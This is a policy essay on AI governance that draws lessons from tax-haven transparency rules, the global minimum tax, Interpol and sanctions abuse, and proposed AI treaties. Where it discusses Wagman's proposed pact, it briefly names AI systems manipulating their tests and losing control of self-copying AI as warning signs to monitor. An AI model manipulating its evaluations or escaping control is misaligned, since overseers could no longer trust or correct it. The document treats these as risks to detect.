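For decades, bank secrecy laws in Switzerland and other havens prevented foreign tax authorities from finding out who had accounts there. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange information. Within five days every haven had agreed. By the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 had declared the era of bank secrecy over.

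In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) tested that claim with confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements. The data showed how much residents of each foreign country held on deposit in each of 13 havens, quarter by quarter, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. Johannesen and Zucman could therefore compare, for example, the change in French deposits in Switzerland after the two countries signed a treaty with the change in deposits that no treaty covered.

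A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 per cent. Some of those deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to react, so if tax evaders held half the money, they withdrew about 22 per cent of theirs. But total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 per cent in every haven with which it had no treaty, but not in havens with which it had one. Cyprus signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and its deposits grew by 60 per cent. Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15 per cent.

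When France and Switzerland revised their treaty in August 2009, one of the richest people in France had $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. Her wealth manager then suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The case became public through a secret recording.

The target of 12 treaties was part of the problem. Havens could meet it by signing with each other, and almost a third of their treaties in 2009 were with other havens. Linking every haven with every country would have taken about 11,000 treaties. The treaties were also weak, because a government could request information only about a particular person it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared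 accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman recommend a "big bang" agreement that covers all havens at once. Their data leave out shares and bonds, and cannot always identify owners who hide behind companies. Still, partial coverage could easily cause the same problem with AI. If an AI agreement covered ten of the twelve countries able to host a dangerous project, the other two could gain business from each country that signed.

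### Automatic exchange of bank information

The United States used a stronger method in the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010. The law requires foreign banks to report their American customers or lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States. Most international banks could not afford this loss, so they complied, and many governments changed their secrecy laws to allow the reporting.

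Other countries wanted the same information. Under the Common Reporting Standard, announced in 2014, banks report foreign residents' accounts to the local tax authority each year, and that authority passes the details to the owner's home country. Tax officials no longer need to suspect someone before they can get this information. Exchanges began in 2017. By 2022 more than 110 jurisdictions were taking part, and they reported accounts worth about $12.6 trillion that year, according to Social Europe.

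The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion has fallen by a factor of about three in ten years. About a quarter of offshore wealth is still untaxed, according to a summary in The Wire. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that offshore wealth stayed at around 7 per cent of household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023. People seem to have kept their money abroad but begun to pay more of the tax they owed on it.

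Later work is more cautious. The best national evidence comes from Denmark, where automatic exchange may have closed up to 70 per cent of the gap between the tax people owed on offshore wealth and the tax they paid. But Parrinello, in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, warns that other countries may not do as well, and that havens report about 40 per cent less wealth than researchers estimate they hold. Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, obtained figures from 26 countries. Among those with the most detailed data, the standard covered from 38 to 93 per cent of offshore wealth. The quality of the reports has improved considerably in recent years.

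Some of the missing wealth is in property or cryptocurrency, which the original standard did not cover, and some belongs to shell companies whose real owners are hard to trace. Many poorer countries receive no information because they cannot afford the systems required to join. Godar and Vergara estimate that 37 per cent of the offshore wealth of people in sub-Saharan Africa falls outside automatic exchange. These governments need help more than pressure, and the same may be true of governments that cannot afford AI inspectors.

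The United States did the most to end bank secrecy abroad, but it never joined the Common Reporting Standard and is now one of the largest gaps in the system. Under FATCA it receives information from foreign banks but sends much less in return, and American banks need not report who is behind an account in a company's name. Godar and Vergara find that Latin Americans hold about 44 per cent of their offshore wealth in the United States. If most of that remains secret, the share of their offshore wealth that tax authorities can see falls from 76 to 44 per cent.

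### Removing the gain from low taxes

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational companies with annual revenue above €750 million. If a haven taxes these companies at a lower rate, the agreement lets other countries collect the difference, though it does not force the haven to raise its taxes.

Suppose a company reports 100 of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent. The haven collects 5, which is 10 less than the minimum. The haven may collect that 10 itself with a *top-up tax*. If it does not, the country where the parent company is based may collect it. If neither does, other countries where the company operates may.

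| Situation | Haven collects | Other countries collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Minimum tax, and the haven stays at 5 per cent | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Minimum tax, and the haven adds its own top-up | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Once other countries apply the minimum, the company pays 15 per cent whatever the haven does. A haven that stays at 5 per cent no longer attracts the company and gives up the other 10 per cent in revenue. Not every country has to take part, because in principle a single participating country where the company has operations could collect the whole 10 per cent and cancel the haven's offer. This differs from bank secrecy, where one uncooperative haven could undermine everyone else's efforts.

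The company may still gain from reporting its profit in the haven. If its home country taxes profits at 25 per cent, moving 100 of profit to the haven used to save 20 and now saves 10.

The full rules also exempt some profit from the top-up if the company has real operations in the haven. From 2033, the exempt amount will be 5 per cent of its payroll there plus 5 per cent of the value of its physical assets there, such as buildings and machines, with higher percentages until then. At the 2033 rates, a company with a payroll of 100 and physical assets worth 300 can exempt 20 of its 100 profit. The top-up is then 10 per cent of the remaining 80, or 8, and the company pays 13 in total. With no payroll or physical assets there, it would pay 15.

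The exemption lets countries compete for factories and jobs while discouraging profits booked there only on paper. A similar exemption in an AI regime would be a mistake, because a dangerous AI project may bring the kind of real investment the exemption rewards, including data centres and researchers.

### The minimum tax in 2026

Some low-tax countries have benefited from the agreement. Ireland expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, although some people there had feared companies would leave. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) asks whether governments will now compete with tax incentives instead. A haven that taxes profits at 15% and returns 8 percentage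 points as a subsidy would not have changed much. In January 2026 governments agreed to treat incentives tied to real operations more generously, according to Göbel and Behrens's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*.

The same package exempted companies with American parents from the rules that let the parent's country or other countries collect a top-up tax. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports that the exemption applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. All 147 members of the negotiating group agreed to it, and only the United States qualified when they announced it, according to RSM.

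The official reason, according to Mayer Brown (2026), is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits strictly enough. But the American minimum tax averages the tax on a company's foreign profits across countries. If a company makes 100 in a haven that charges 5 per cent and 100 in a country that charges 30 per cent, it pays 35 on 200, or 17.5 per cent. That rate is above the American minimum, so the company owes no extra tax on its profit in the haven.

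American power was another reason. In 2025 Congress considered a punitive tax on investors from countries that applied the minimum tax to American companies, and dropped it after the G7 promised an exemption that June. According to A&O Shearman, governments were also disputing tariffs and taxes on digital services. Some EU members were still objecting in December.

Grant Thornton points out that American companies must still pay a top-up tax that the haven itself charges. In the example, an American company would pay 15 if the haven kept its top-up. If the haven repealed it, the company would pay 5 there, and no other country could use the agreement to collect the missing 10. A haven with mostly American companies therefore has a new reason to repeal its top-up, although it would lose revenue from companies from other countries.

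In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges prefer the side-by-side system to abandoning the minimum tax. The EU Tax Observatory had judged the tax a disappointment even before the exemption.

### What carries over to AI

Pressure on havens worked best when they had something to lose in larger markets. FATCA threatened banks' access to American payments, and the FATF's lists threatened countries' access to foreign banks. Most countries that hosted AI under permissive rules would depend on others for chips, cloud services and customers. North Korea and Iran have been on the FATF's blacklist for years without meeting its demands, so this kind of pressure may do little to a government that has already accepted isolation.

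Cloud companies could play the part of banks. If the main AI states fined any cloud company that rented chips for a forbidden training run, and published a list of countries that supervised AI badly, cloud companies would have a reason to check customers in those countries more closely. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so there would be far fewer firms to supervise than there are banks. But a bank can see the payments it handles, whereas a cloud company may know only how many chips a customer is using and for how long. The method would also miss anyone who owned their own chips.

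The minimum tax is harder to copy for AI, because other countries can collect missing tax years later but cannot add safeguards to a training run that has already ended in disaster. They could refuse to buy services from any model trained without the agreed safeguards, wherever it was trained. That would remove much of the profit from being a permissive host without requiring the host's consent, but it would not deter a project that didn't need customers.

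Several of these outcomes depended on American support. FATCA opened the way for automatic exchange, and American opposition forced the exemption from the minimum tax. The FATF has never listed the United States or China. Exempting the strongest country from tax rules costs the others revenue, but exempting the strongest countries from AI rules would leave out most of the risk, because they also have the most dangerous projects.

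Tax authorities can also tolerate some evasion. Reducing it by two-thirds is a great success, because every recovered euro is worth having. Suppose instead that twelve hosts each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing an AI catastrophe. Closing eight of them would be well worth doing, but it would still leave an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, down from 22 per cent.

Governments also had time to correct their mistakes. They began pressing havens to share tax information in the late 1990s, tried weak treaties in 2009 and started automatic exchange in 2017. They may not have twenty years to develop an AI regime, so it would make sense to start with broad coverage and automatic reporting.

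### Shlomit Wagman's proposed AI pact

Shlomit Wagman, who formerly headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the FATF's Risk Group, argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (May 2026) that finance is a better model for AI governance than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. The contrast is weaker for the largest training runs, since satellites can photograph the data centres.

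Wagman proposes that a broad coalition such as the G20 agree on a few shared norms, and that panels of public and private experts judge whether states and companies meet them. Those that comply would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face rising costs. The panels would assess results rather than prescribe technical methods. That could avoid one weakness of the FATF's early evaluations, which focused on whether countries had passed the right laws.

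*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies this thinking to the two leading AI states and again draws on Wagman's experience of international cooperation. She thinks they need to agree only on what would be catastrophic for both, such as losing control of AI that can copy itself. They would choose warning signs in advance, including a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, AI systems trying to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in computing power. If these signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached the dangerous ability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying becomes the better choice.

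The FATF's record supports part of this plan. The United States and China are both members and accept its evaluations, so rivals can review each other without much trust. But nearly all the pressure from its lists has fallen on small and medium-sized countries, and neither superpower has faced the penalty that Wagman's pact would need to threaten. The evaluators' work is also less sensitive. They read laws and interview officials, whereas an inspector checking Wagman's warning signs would need a rival laboratory's internal research records.

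## How authoritarian states misuse global enforcement tools

Police and banks act on international alerts partly because they cannot investigate every accusation themselves. A government that wants to punish a critic abroad can exploit this by accusing them of theft or terrorism. This falls far short of permanent rule, but it weakens a protection against it, because exiles can help correct a dictatorship only while they are out of its reach. The best-documented cases involve Interpol, which helps police forces find fugitives, and the rules against terrorist financing.

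### From an accusation to an arrest abroad

Interpol has 196 member countries but cannot arrest anyone. Its best-known tool is the *red notice*, which asks police in every member country to find and arrest a person.

1. A country's national bureau, the office that connects its police to Interpol, requests a notice. It needs a domestic arrest warrant or court order.
2. An Interpol task force of lawyers and police officers reviews the request. Other countries cannot see it until the task force approves it.
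3. Interpol sends the approved notice to all its members.
4. Each country decides how to respond. Many treat a red notice as a valid request for provisional arrest, according to Interpol (2025). Governments may also refuse the person a visa, and banks may close their accounts and call it a commercial decision, as the legal consultancy IHR Advisors describes. Nobody has to tell the person that the record exists.

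A government can get around part of this process by sending a request, called a *diffusion*, directly to the countries it chooses. According to Interpol's *Compliance and review*, diffusions for wanted people arrive by email before the task force has finished its review, with a warning that Interpol has not authorised them. If the task force then rejects one, Interpol tells the recipients to update their databases, but by then the wanted person may be in jail.

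Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids activities of a political, military, religious or racial character, and Article 2 commits the organisation to the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Many cases mix politics with ordinary crime, such as when an opposition politician is accused of embezzlement, and reviewers must decide whether politics predominates. Under a refugee policy that its members endorsed in 2017, Interpol normally refuses a notice against a recognised refugee if the request comes from the country the refugee fled. The policy works only if Interpol knows that the person is a refugee, and it does not cover people who are still hoping for asylum.

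People who think Interpol holds unlawful data about them can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, whose independent members can order Interpol to delete it. But the commission does not determine whether either side's claims are true. In a speech, the commission acknowledged the criticism that countries can exploit this limit if they understand it. An invented fraud charge with convincing paperwork is therefore more likely to stay in Interpol's files than an openly political charge.

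### Idris Hasan and Igor Pestrikov

Idris Hasan is a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim people whom China has persecuted. He left China in 2012 and settled in Turkey. In July 2021 he set off by plane for Amsterdam, hoping to claim asylum, but Moroccan police arrested him on the way because of an Interpol red notice that China had requested. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month. *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that Morocco still held him for 43 months, because China had asked for his extradition and a Moroccan court had approved it. Morocco released him in 2025, and he now lives in Canada.

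Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian magnesium company that the state wanted to nationalise. He fled to France in 2022 after the authorities accused him of abetting the misappropriation of funds, and Russia requested his arrest through an Interpol diffusion. The commission took seven months to consider his complaint. In April 2024 it told him that Interpol had removed the request, having found Russia's information "formulaic" and the case mostly political, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. France never sent him back, but for nearly two years he could not travel abroad. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) adds that he could not rent a flat and that his bank accounts were frozen.

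Interpol reached the right decision in both cases. It acted quickly in Hasan's, but cancelling the notice did not undo the arrest it had caused.

### How common is the abuse?

Interpol published 19,568 red notices in 2025, up almost 26 per cent from 15,548 in 2024, according to Bromund in *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects*. About 86,000 are in circulation, and the public can see fewer than a tenth of them.

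In 2024 the task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, up from 1,598 the year before. Red Notice Monitor, a site edited by defence lawyers, reports that 194 of these broke the ban on political and similar cases and 111 violated human rights. The other 2,157 were refused or cancelled on "other grounds", such as incomplete documents, though some of these may also have been political. The commission separately removed the files of at least 322 people who had complained.

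Interpol argues that abuse is rare. It told Euronews (2023) that it had issued 23,716 alerts for wanted people in 2021 and refused or cancelled 483, about 2 per cent, for political or human rights reasons. But even if only 1 per cent of today's red notices were abusive, that would be 860 people. The 2 per cent also includes only the abuse that Interpol detected. Fair Trials (2022), which campaigns for defendants' rights, adds that such figures combine new requests with old entries, so they do not show what share of requests are abusive.

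Complaints suggest a much higher rate of violations. Bromund's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF* reports that only 40 per cent of the data the commission examined in 2024 complied with the rules. But people with strong cases and good lawyers are the most likely to complain, so that figure can't be applied to all 86,000 notices. The true rate is unknown, and Interpol makes it harder to estimate by refusing to publish how many notices each country requests.

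### What the leaked files revealed

In January 2026 the French investigative site Disclose and the BBC published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol documents. In September 2024 Russia had 4,817 red notices and 5,240 diffusions in circulation, more than any other country. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* ranks Tajikistan third, China seventh and Turkey ninth. A high number does not prove abuse, since large countries have many real fugitives. But close to half of the 194 files linked to Russia that Interpol's review commission examined in 2024 broke Interpol's rules.

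Those complaints came after Interpol had restricted Russia. From March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, every Russian notice and diffusion needed approval from its headquarters. In the first four months of 2024, Interpol blocked 14 requests, seven of which were for the prosecutor and judges of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for President Putin's arrest a year earlier.

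Russia also used Interpol's messaging system, which lets national bureaus ask each other for information without issuing a notice that the target could challenge. In February 2023 it asked Germany and Armenia for information about Armen Aramyan without mentioning that he was a journalist in exile. Turkey's bureau gave Russia detailed information about two of Putin's opponents.

Belarus got around the checks another way, by reporting the car of Veronika Tsepkalo, an opposition figure, as stolen. Border police arrested her in August 2024 as she drove from Albania to Greece. Nearly two months later, Interpol deleted 83 Belarusian vehicles from its database.

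Interpol has since relaxed its restrictions on Russia, although Disclose describes them as eased in one article and lifted in another. Charlie Magri, a lawyer who used to work at Interpol, told Tatlow that even specialists are not sure. Turkey has faced no restrictions, although more of its requests broke the rules than most countries', according to an internal memo from January 2025.

Turkey seems to have adapted to Interpol's stricter review. According to Bromund, it looked for charges more likely to pass as Interpol grew wary of Turkey's terrorism accusations. In July 2026 Turkey announced that it had brought back 526 wanted people from abroad that year, 225 of them accused of public order offences, which in Turkey can include spreading "disinformation". At least 27 of the 526 were named in red notices, but Turkey has not said how many of the others it found through Interpol.

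Disclose concludes that democracies rarely misuse Interpol notices. Japan, however, used one to pursue the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson for 13 years. He spent five months in prison in Greenland in 2024 before Denmark refused to extradite him, and Interpol accepted in 2025 that the case had political elements.

On 1 December 2026, Interpol's members voted unanimously to make the Silver Notice permanent (Interpol, 2026). The notice asks other countries to trace assets linked to crime. Ben Keith, a lawyer who challenges Interpol notices, welcomes it as a tool against criminals but told Tatlow that it has fewer checks than a red notice and is harder to remove. He expects banks to respond by freezing accounts, and people may be bankrupt by the time they get a notice deleted.

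### Terrorist financing and Turkey's Law 7262

On 28 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money without delay. The resolution does not define terrorism, so a government could use its own definition and still say it was meeting a UN obligation.

A month later the FATF, whose grey list makes banks wary of the countries on it, issued what is now Recommendation 8. In the original version, the FATF described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorists and told countries to review the laws governing them. Governments that already wanted more control over charities and human rights groups could now expect a better FATF rating for imposing it.

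Turkey shows how this can happen. In December 2019 the FATF published an evaluation that found serious gaps in Turkey's rules, including those on financing weapons of mass destruction. A year later Turkey's parliament passed Law 7262, officially to stop the financing of such weapons, but most of its 43 articles dealt with other matters. The law increased inspections of associations, raised the fines for collecting donations without permission, and let the interior minister suspend an association's officers while they were on trial for financing terrorism. If that was not enough, the minister could suspend the association itself and ask a court to confirm the decision.

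These powers are dangerous in a country whose courts interpret terrorism broadly. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the rights of a teacher convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation mainly because he had used a messaging app. The FATF had called for measures aimed at organisations at real risk, but Amnesty International argued in its 2021 report *Weaponizing Counterterrorism* that Turkey's law did the opposite by burdening all organisations.

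The law did not keep Turkey off the grey list either. The FATF added the country in October 2021, asking it not to discourage legitimate work such as fundraising, and removed it in June 2024.

The FATF has changed Recommendation 8 twice. In 2016 it dropped the claim that non-profits are particularly vulnerable, but Turkey still passed Law 7262 four years later. In late 2023 it told countries to identify the organisations at risk and apply "focused, proportionate and risk-based" measures to them, without unduly disrupting the rest.

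There is little sign so far that this has changed what governments do. Countries go years between evaluations, so the FATF has judged few of them by the new wording. In 2024 it rated India only partially compliant with Recommendation 8 and told it to focus on real risks. India requires organisations to have a licence to receive foreign donations, and has cancelled more than 20,000 of these licences. The rating had few consequences for India because it stayed off the grey list. A country risks a bad grade for controlling its charities too tightly, but could lose foreign banks if its controls are too loose.

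### Democracies and financial sanctions

Democracies have more opportunity to misuse financial sanctions than red notices, because they control the banks and currencies that other countries need. In October 2001 the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United States accused of financing terrorism, to its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his rights because nobody had told him the evidence against him, but he stayed on the UN list until 2012.

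Governments also stretch these powers beyond their original purpose. In 2008 Britain froze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, under a law it had passed after the September 11 attacks. In February 2022 Canada used emergency powers against truck drivers blocking central Ottawa, and banks froze about 280 accounts without a court order. The freezes soon ended, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally.

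The International Criminal Court has faced pressure from both Russia and the United States. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. American officials argue that the court has no authority over citizens of countries that never joined it. Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned French judge, has described losing access to ordinary banking and online services in Europe, even though the sanctions are not law there. Interpol could block Russia's requests targeting the court's officials because someone outside Russia reviewed them, but no international body reviews American sanctions before they take effect.

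Even with these cases, democracies are less abusive than dictatorships. Kadi and the Canadian protesters won in independent courts, which a Russian or Chinese dissident could hardly expect to do at home. But a safety regime that did not review its democratic members would depend on them to stay democratic and to show restraint towards foreigners, who cannot vote in their elections.

### Which reforms have reduced abuse?

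Better review has stopped some abuse, though nobody has measured how much. Interpol set up its task force in 2016. Refusals and cancellations on political or human rights grounds fell from 483 in 2021 to 305 in 2024, while the number of red notices rose. Governments may have sent fewer abusive requests, or they may have learned to disguise them, as Turkey's change of charges suggests.

In the commission's figures, the share of examined data that broke the rules also fell, from 74 per cent in 2022 to 60 per cent in 2024. This is the most encouraging figure available, but the drop could also reflect a change in who complains.

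Interpol has not provided enough staff for the growing workload. The task force has 45 people, according to Red Notice Monitor. Interpol published about 435 red notices per task force member in 2025, or roughly two per working day, not counting diffusions, refused requests and notices already in circulation. Estlund Law's *Lyon, France* reports that the commission received a record 2,586 admissible requests in 2024. Bromund says the commission is seriously late in deciding many cases because its resources have not kept pace with their number and complexity.

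Restricting Russia's access has had mixed results. It stopped Russia's requests for the court's officials, but Russia kept using police messages. Publishing more data by country might deter abuse at little cost, and Magri calls this the most important step Interpol could take. Interpol replies that its data rules forbid this and that naming countries could harm police cooperation.

Interpol's members amended its data rules and the commission's statute in November 2025, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026). The statute was under further review in July 2026. Published figures do not yet show whether the amendments have helped. *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) warns that a proposed agreement on Interpol's legal immunities would make it easier for autocracies to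 persecute people who have fled.

The clearest success was a reform of the list that Kadi was on. In 2009 the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off automatically unless all fifteen Council members agree within 60 days to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. About two-thirds of the people and organisations whose cases the ombudsperson has completed have come off the list. The reform put the burden on governments that wanted to keep a sanction, but it covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list.

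### How governments could misuse AI enforcement

An AI safety regime might have several powers that governments could turn against their opponents.

| Power | Possible misuse | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A worldwide list of restricted researchers | A government adds an exiled scientist, who can no longer get a visa or rent computing power | Red notices |
| Remote shutoff of chips | A government reports an opposition newspaper's servers as an illegal training site | Frozen bank accounts |
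| Inspection data | A government asks where a critic works, or passes a foreign company's designs to a competitor | Russia's messages about Aramyan |
| Accusations of illegal training | Prosecutors charge an opponent and call the evidence too dangerous to publish | Terrorism charges |

Vague offences make all of these easier. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is fairly precise, and at the prices used earlier, breaking it would take about $560,000 of computing power, so few exiled journalists could plausibly be accused of it. If better algorithms forced the limit down to 10^22 FLOP, breaking it would cost about $5,600, and a government could accuse almost anyone with a credit card. Bans on research are vaguer. MIRI's draft treaty would have governments stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited work on AI training, and a hostile prosecutor could interpret that as broadly as Turkey's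 courts have interpreted terrorism.

Interpol presumes that member states make requests in good faith, partly because it cannot retry every case. AI inspectors could check accusations more thoroughly where physical evidence exists, since they could visit the site and examine the chips. This would be much harder if the accusing government controlled the site, or if the evidence was an algorithm they could not safely show to the defence.

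A red notice needs foreign officials to act on it, and they can refuse, as Denmark's did with Watson. Chips that stop working when a licence expires would remove this protection. If one government's accusation could block a licence renewal, a newspaper in another country might lose its servers before any judge had reviewed the case. Requiring several governments to approve a shutoff would help only if each examined the evidence independently instead of trusting whoever sent it.

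Slow appeals are harder to fix for AI than for policing. A dangerous training run might take 100 days, so it would finish before an AI regulator could stop it if the regulator took seven months to decide, as Interpol's commission did with Pestrikov. The regulator would sometimes have to stop the run first and hear the appeal afterwards, and the delay would hurt innocent developers. But money can compensate a company for idle chips much better than it can compensate Hasan for 43 months in jail. Leaked inspection data is worse, because once a foreign government learns where somebody lives, an appeal can't reverse that.

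Finally, a government that makes a false accusation faces few consequences. Interpol can suspend a country's right to request notices, but that may also make it harder to catch real criminals there, which gives Interpol a reason to be lenient. An AI regime would face the same problem with the United States and China. If it suspended either for abusing inspections, it could lose access to that country's laboratories, so the members with the most dangerous projects would also be the hardest to punish.

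## Terms on which exit rights and a safety regime could coexist

Most of the freedoms that protect people from a bad government are compatible with a worldwide ban on catastrophic AI. This suggests a settlement in which people may leave any jurisdiction and jurisdictions may differ on everything beyond the ban, but no one may opt out of the ban itself.

Under the settlement, a state loses the freedom to host prohibited AI work, even if its voters want the project and its experts think it safe. This loss is easier to defend if the floor covers only irreversible harm that crosses borders and that the host could not insure against. A government that allows such a risk is also deciding for foreigners, who have no vote there. But if the floor forbids something harmless, no country will be left to reveal the mistake by allowing it, as Britain revealed the harm done by American drug rules.

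A person who leaves a state also needs another state to admit her, which the settlement cannot guarantee. A government might want to stop AI researchers from emigrating in case they continue forbidden work abroad, but it has much less reason to if the settlement's ban also applies where they are going. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, covers a company in one country that hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. It requires each of the three governments to stop the part that happens on its own territory.

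### Terms that might limit the enforcer

The floor could be a closed list, so that adding a prohibition would take a new treaty. Governments have done this with weapons. A 1995 protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people, and banning other weapons takes separate protocols. Researchers would know in advance what is forbidden, and officials could not add unemployment or misinformation to their duties. MIRI's draft is more open, because its technical body can propose changes to what counts as a dangerous AI activity, and the changes need only American and Chinese consent.

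A closed list can leave out a danger that nobody foresaw. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses the same problem for a code of law that would bind space colonies but otherwise let them govern themselves. A code that was too broad and too hard to change could close off moral and social progress, but rogue actors would get round one that was too short or rewrite one that was too easy to change.

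The floor can also expand without a new item, because lowering the training limit far enough would extend the same ban to home computers. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander argues that people need not fear for their laptops, because the chips in question cost about $40,000 each. A treaty could guarantee this by forbidding inspectors to monitor any device below a certain computing power. But the guarantee would leave a gap in the ban once better algorithms made dangerous training possible on such devices.

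A second safeguard would bar inspectors from building AI, so that the people who approve the most capable systems do not also own them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes audit developers, with authority to pause work if the risks are unacceptable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar division within a single project, having one team manage the risks and another estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

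This separation is weak in MIRI's draft. Members cannot use models they did not train, but the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which have the most to gain from other developers' secrets. Inspectors who never build AI may also fall behind the people they inspect. They would then have to rely on the developers' explanations, or the developers' own AI, to check the work.

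Enforcement could require the consent of several independent parties, as with chips that run only on licences signed by more than one government. Under MIRI's draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs both American and Chinese consent, and inspectors can carry out at most 20 a year in any one country, but a single member may launch a military strike on its own judgement. It would be safer to let a few members order an inspection and require many to approve an attack.

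Requiring consent can also mean that nobody acts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the forecasting group recommends rather than predicts, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under "Plan A", the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. If one country cheats, the other is supposed to destroy the cheater's data centres.

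Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that a country would attack another country's data centres for breaking a safety agreement. The cheating country would retaliate, and both would lose their data centres and perhaps most of their industry. The cheating country might also have copied its model elsewhere beforehand, so the attack might not destroy it.

An expiry date, like the sunset clauses Carlsmith suggests, is another safeguard. For example, the inspectors could lose their powers every five years unless two-thirds of all members voted to renew them. A captured council could not keep the regime going by blocking the vote, because the regime would end without one. But the regime could also end while people still needed it.

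People accused of forbidden work need to be able to appeal to someone other than the government accusing them, and sometimes they need a country to flee to. MIRI's draft promises asylum and safe travel to people who report violations, and to their families. It cites American precedents, including a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

The draft does much less for people who are reported. A country could give them asylum without becoming a haven for dangerous work. Some treaties on hijacking and torture require a country either to extradite a suspect or to consider prosecuting them itself, and an AI treaty could do the same. A falsely accused researcher would then get a trial in a country with no reason to persecute her. This would fail if her accusers claimed that the evidence was too dangerous to share with a foreign court.

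Finally, countries outside the regime could receive a share of AI's benefits if they obeyed the floor. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes reserving 10 per cent of the shares in an international AI project for countries "in good standing", meaning they have not exceeded the project's training limit without permission or attacked its members. These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

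Half of the 10 per cent would go to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, each of about 190 countries would get some $260 million, plus about $6 per inhabitant. A country of 50 million people would receive roughly $570 million a year. The permissive host in the earlier example stood to gain $10 billion from one project, so these payments would probably not change its mind. They would also give the coalition more power over countries that came to depend on the money.

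### Forethought's interim arrangement

Forethought has proposed an international project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the global satellite communications network. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong, but the proposal shows how a powerful coalition might bind itself to give up control later.

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build Intelsat alone, but in 1964 it agreed on interim rules with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them.

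Talks on permanent rules for Intelsat began in 1969. When the new rules took effect in 1973, they capped the American share at 40 per cent and began to transfer management from an American company to the organization itself. They also made it easier to set up the regional systems that later competed with it.

The United States, as the dominant member, gave up control of a communications network on terms it had accepted in advance. But it could not have used the network to disarm the other members, so keeping control of it was worth far less than keeping control of superintelligence might be.

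The founders of Forethought's AI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| Shareholders | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

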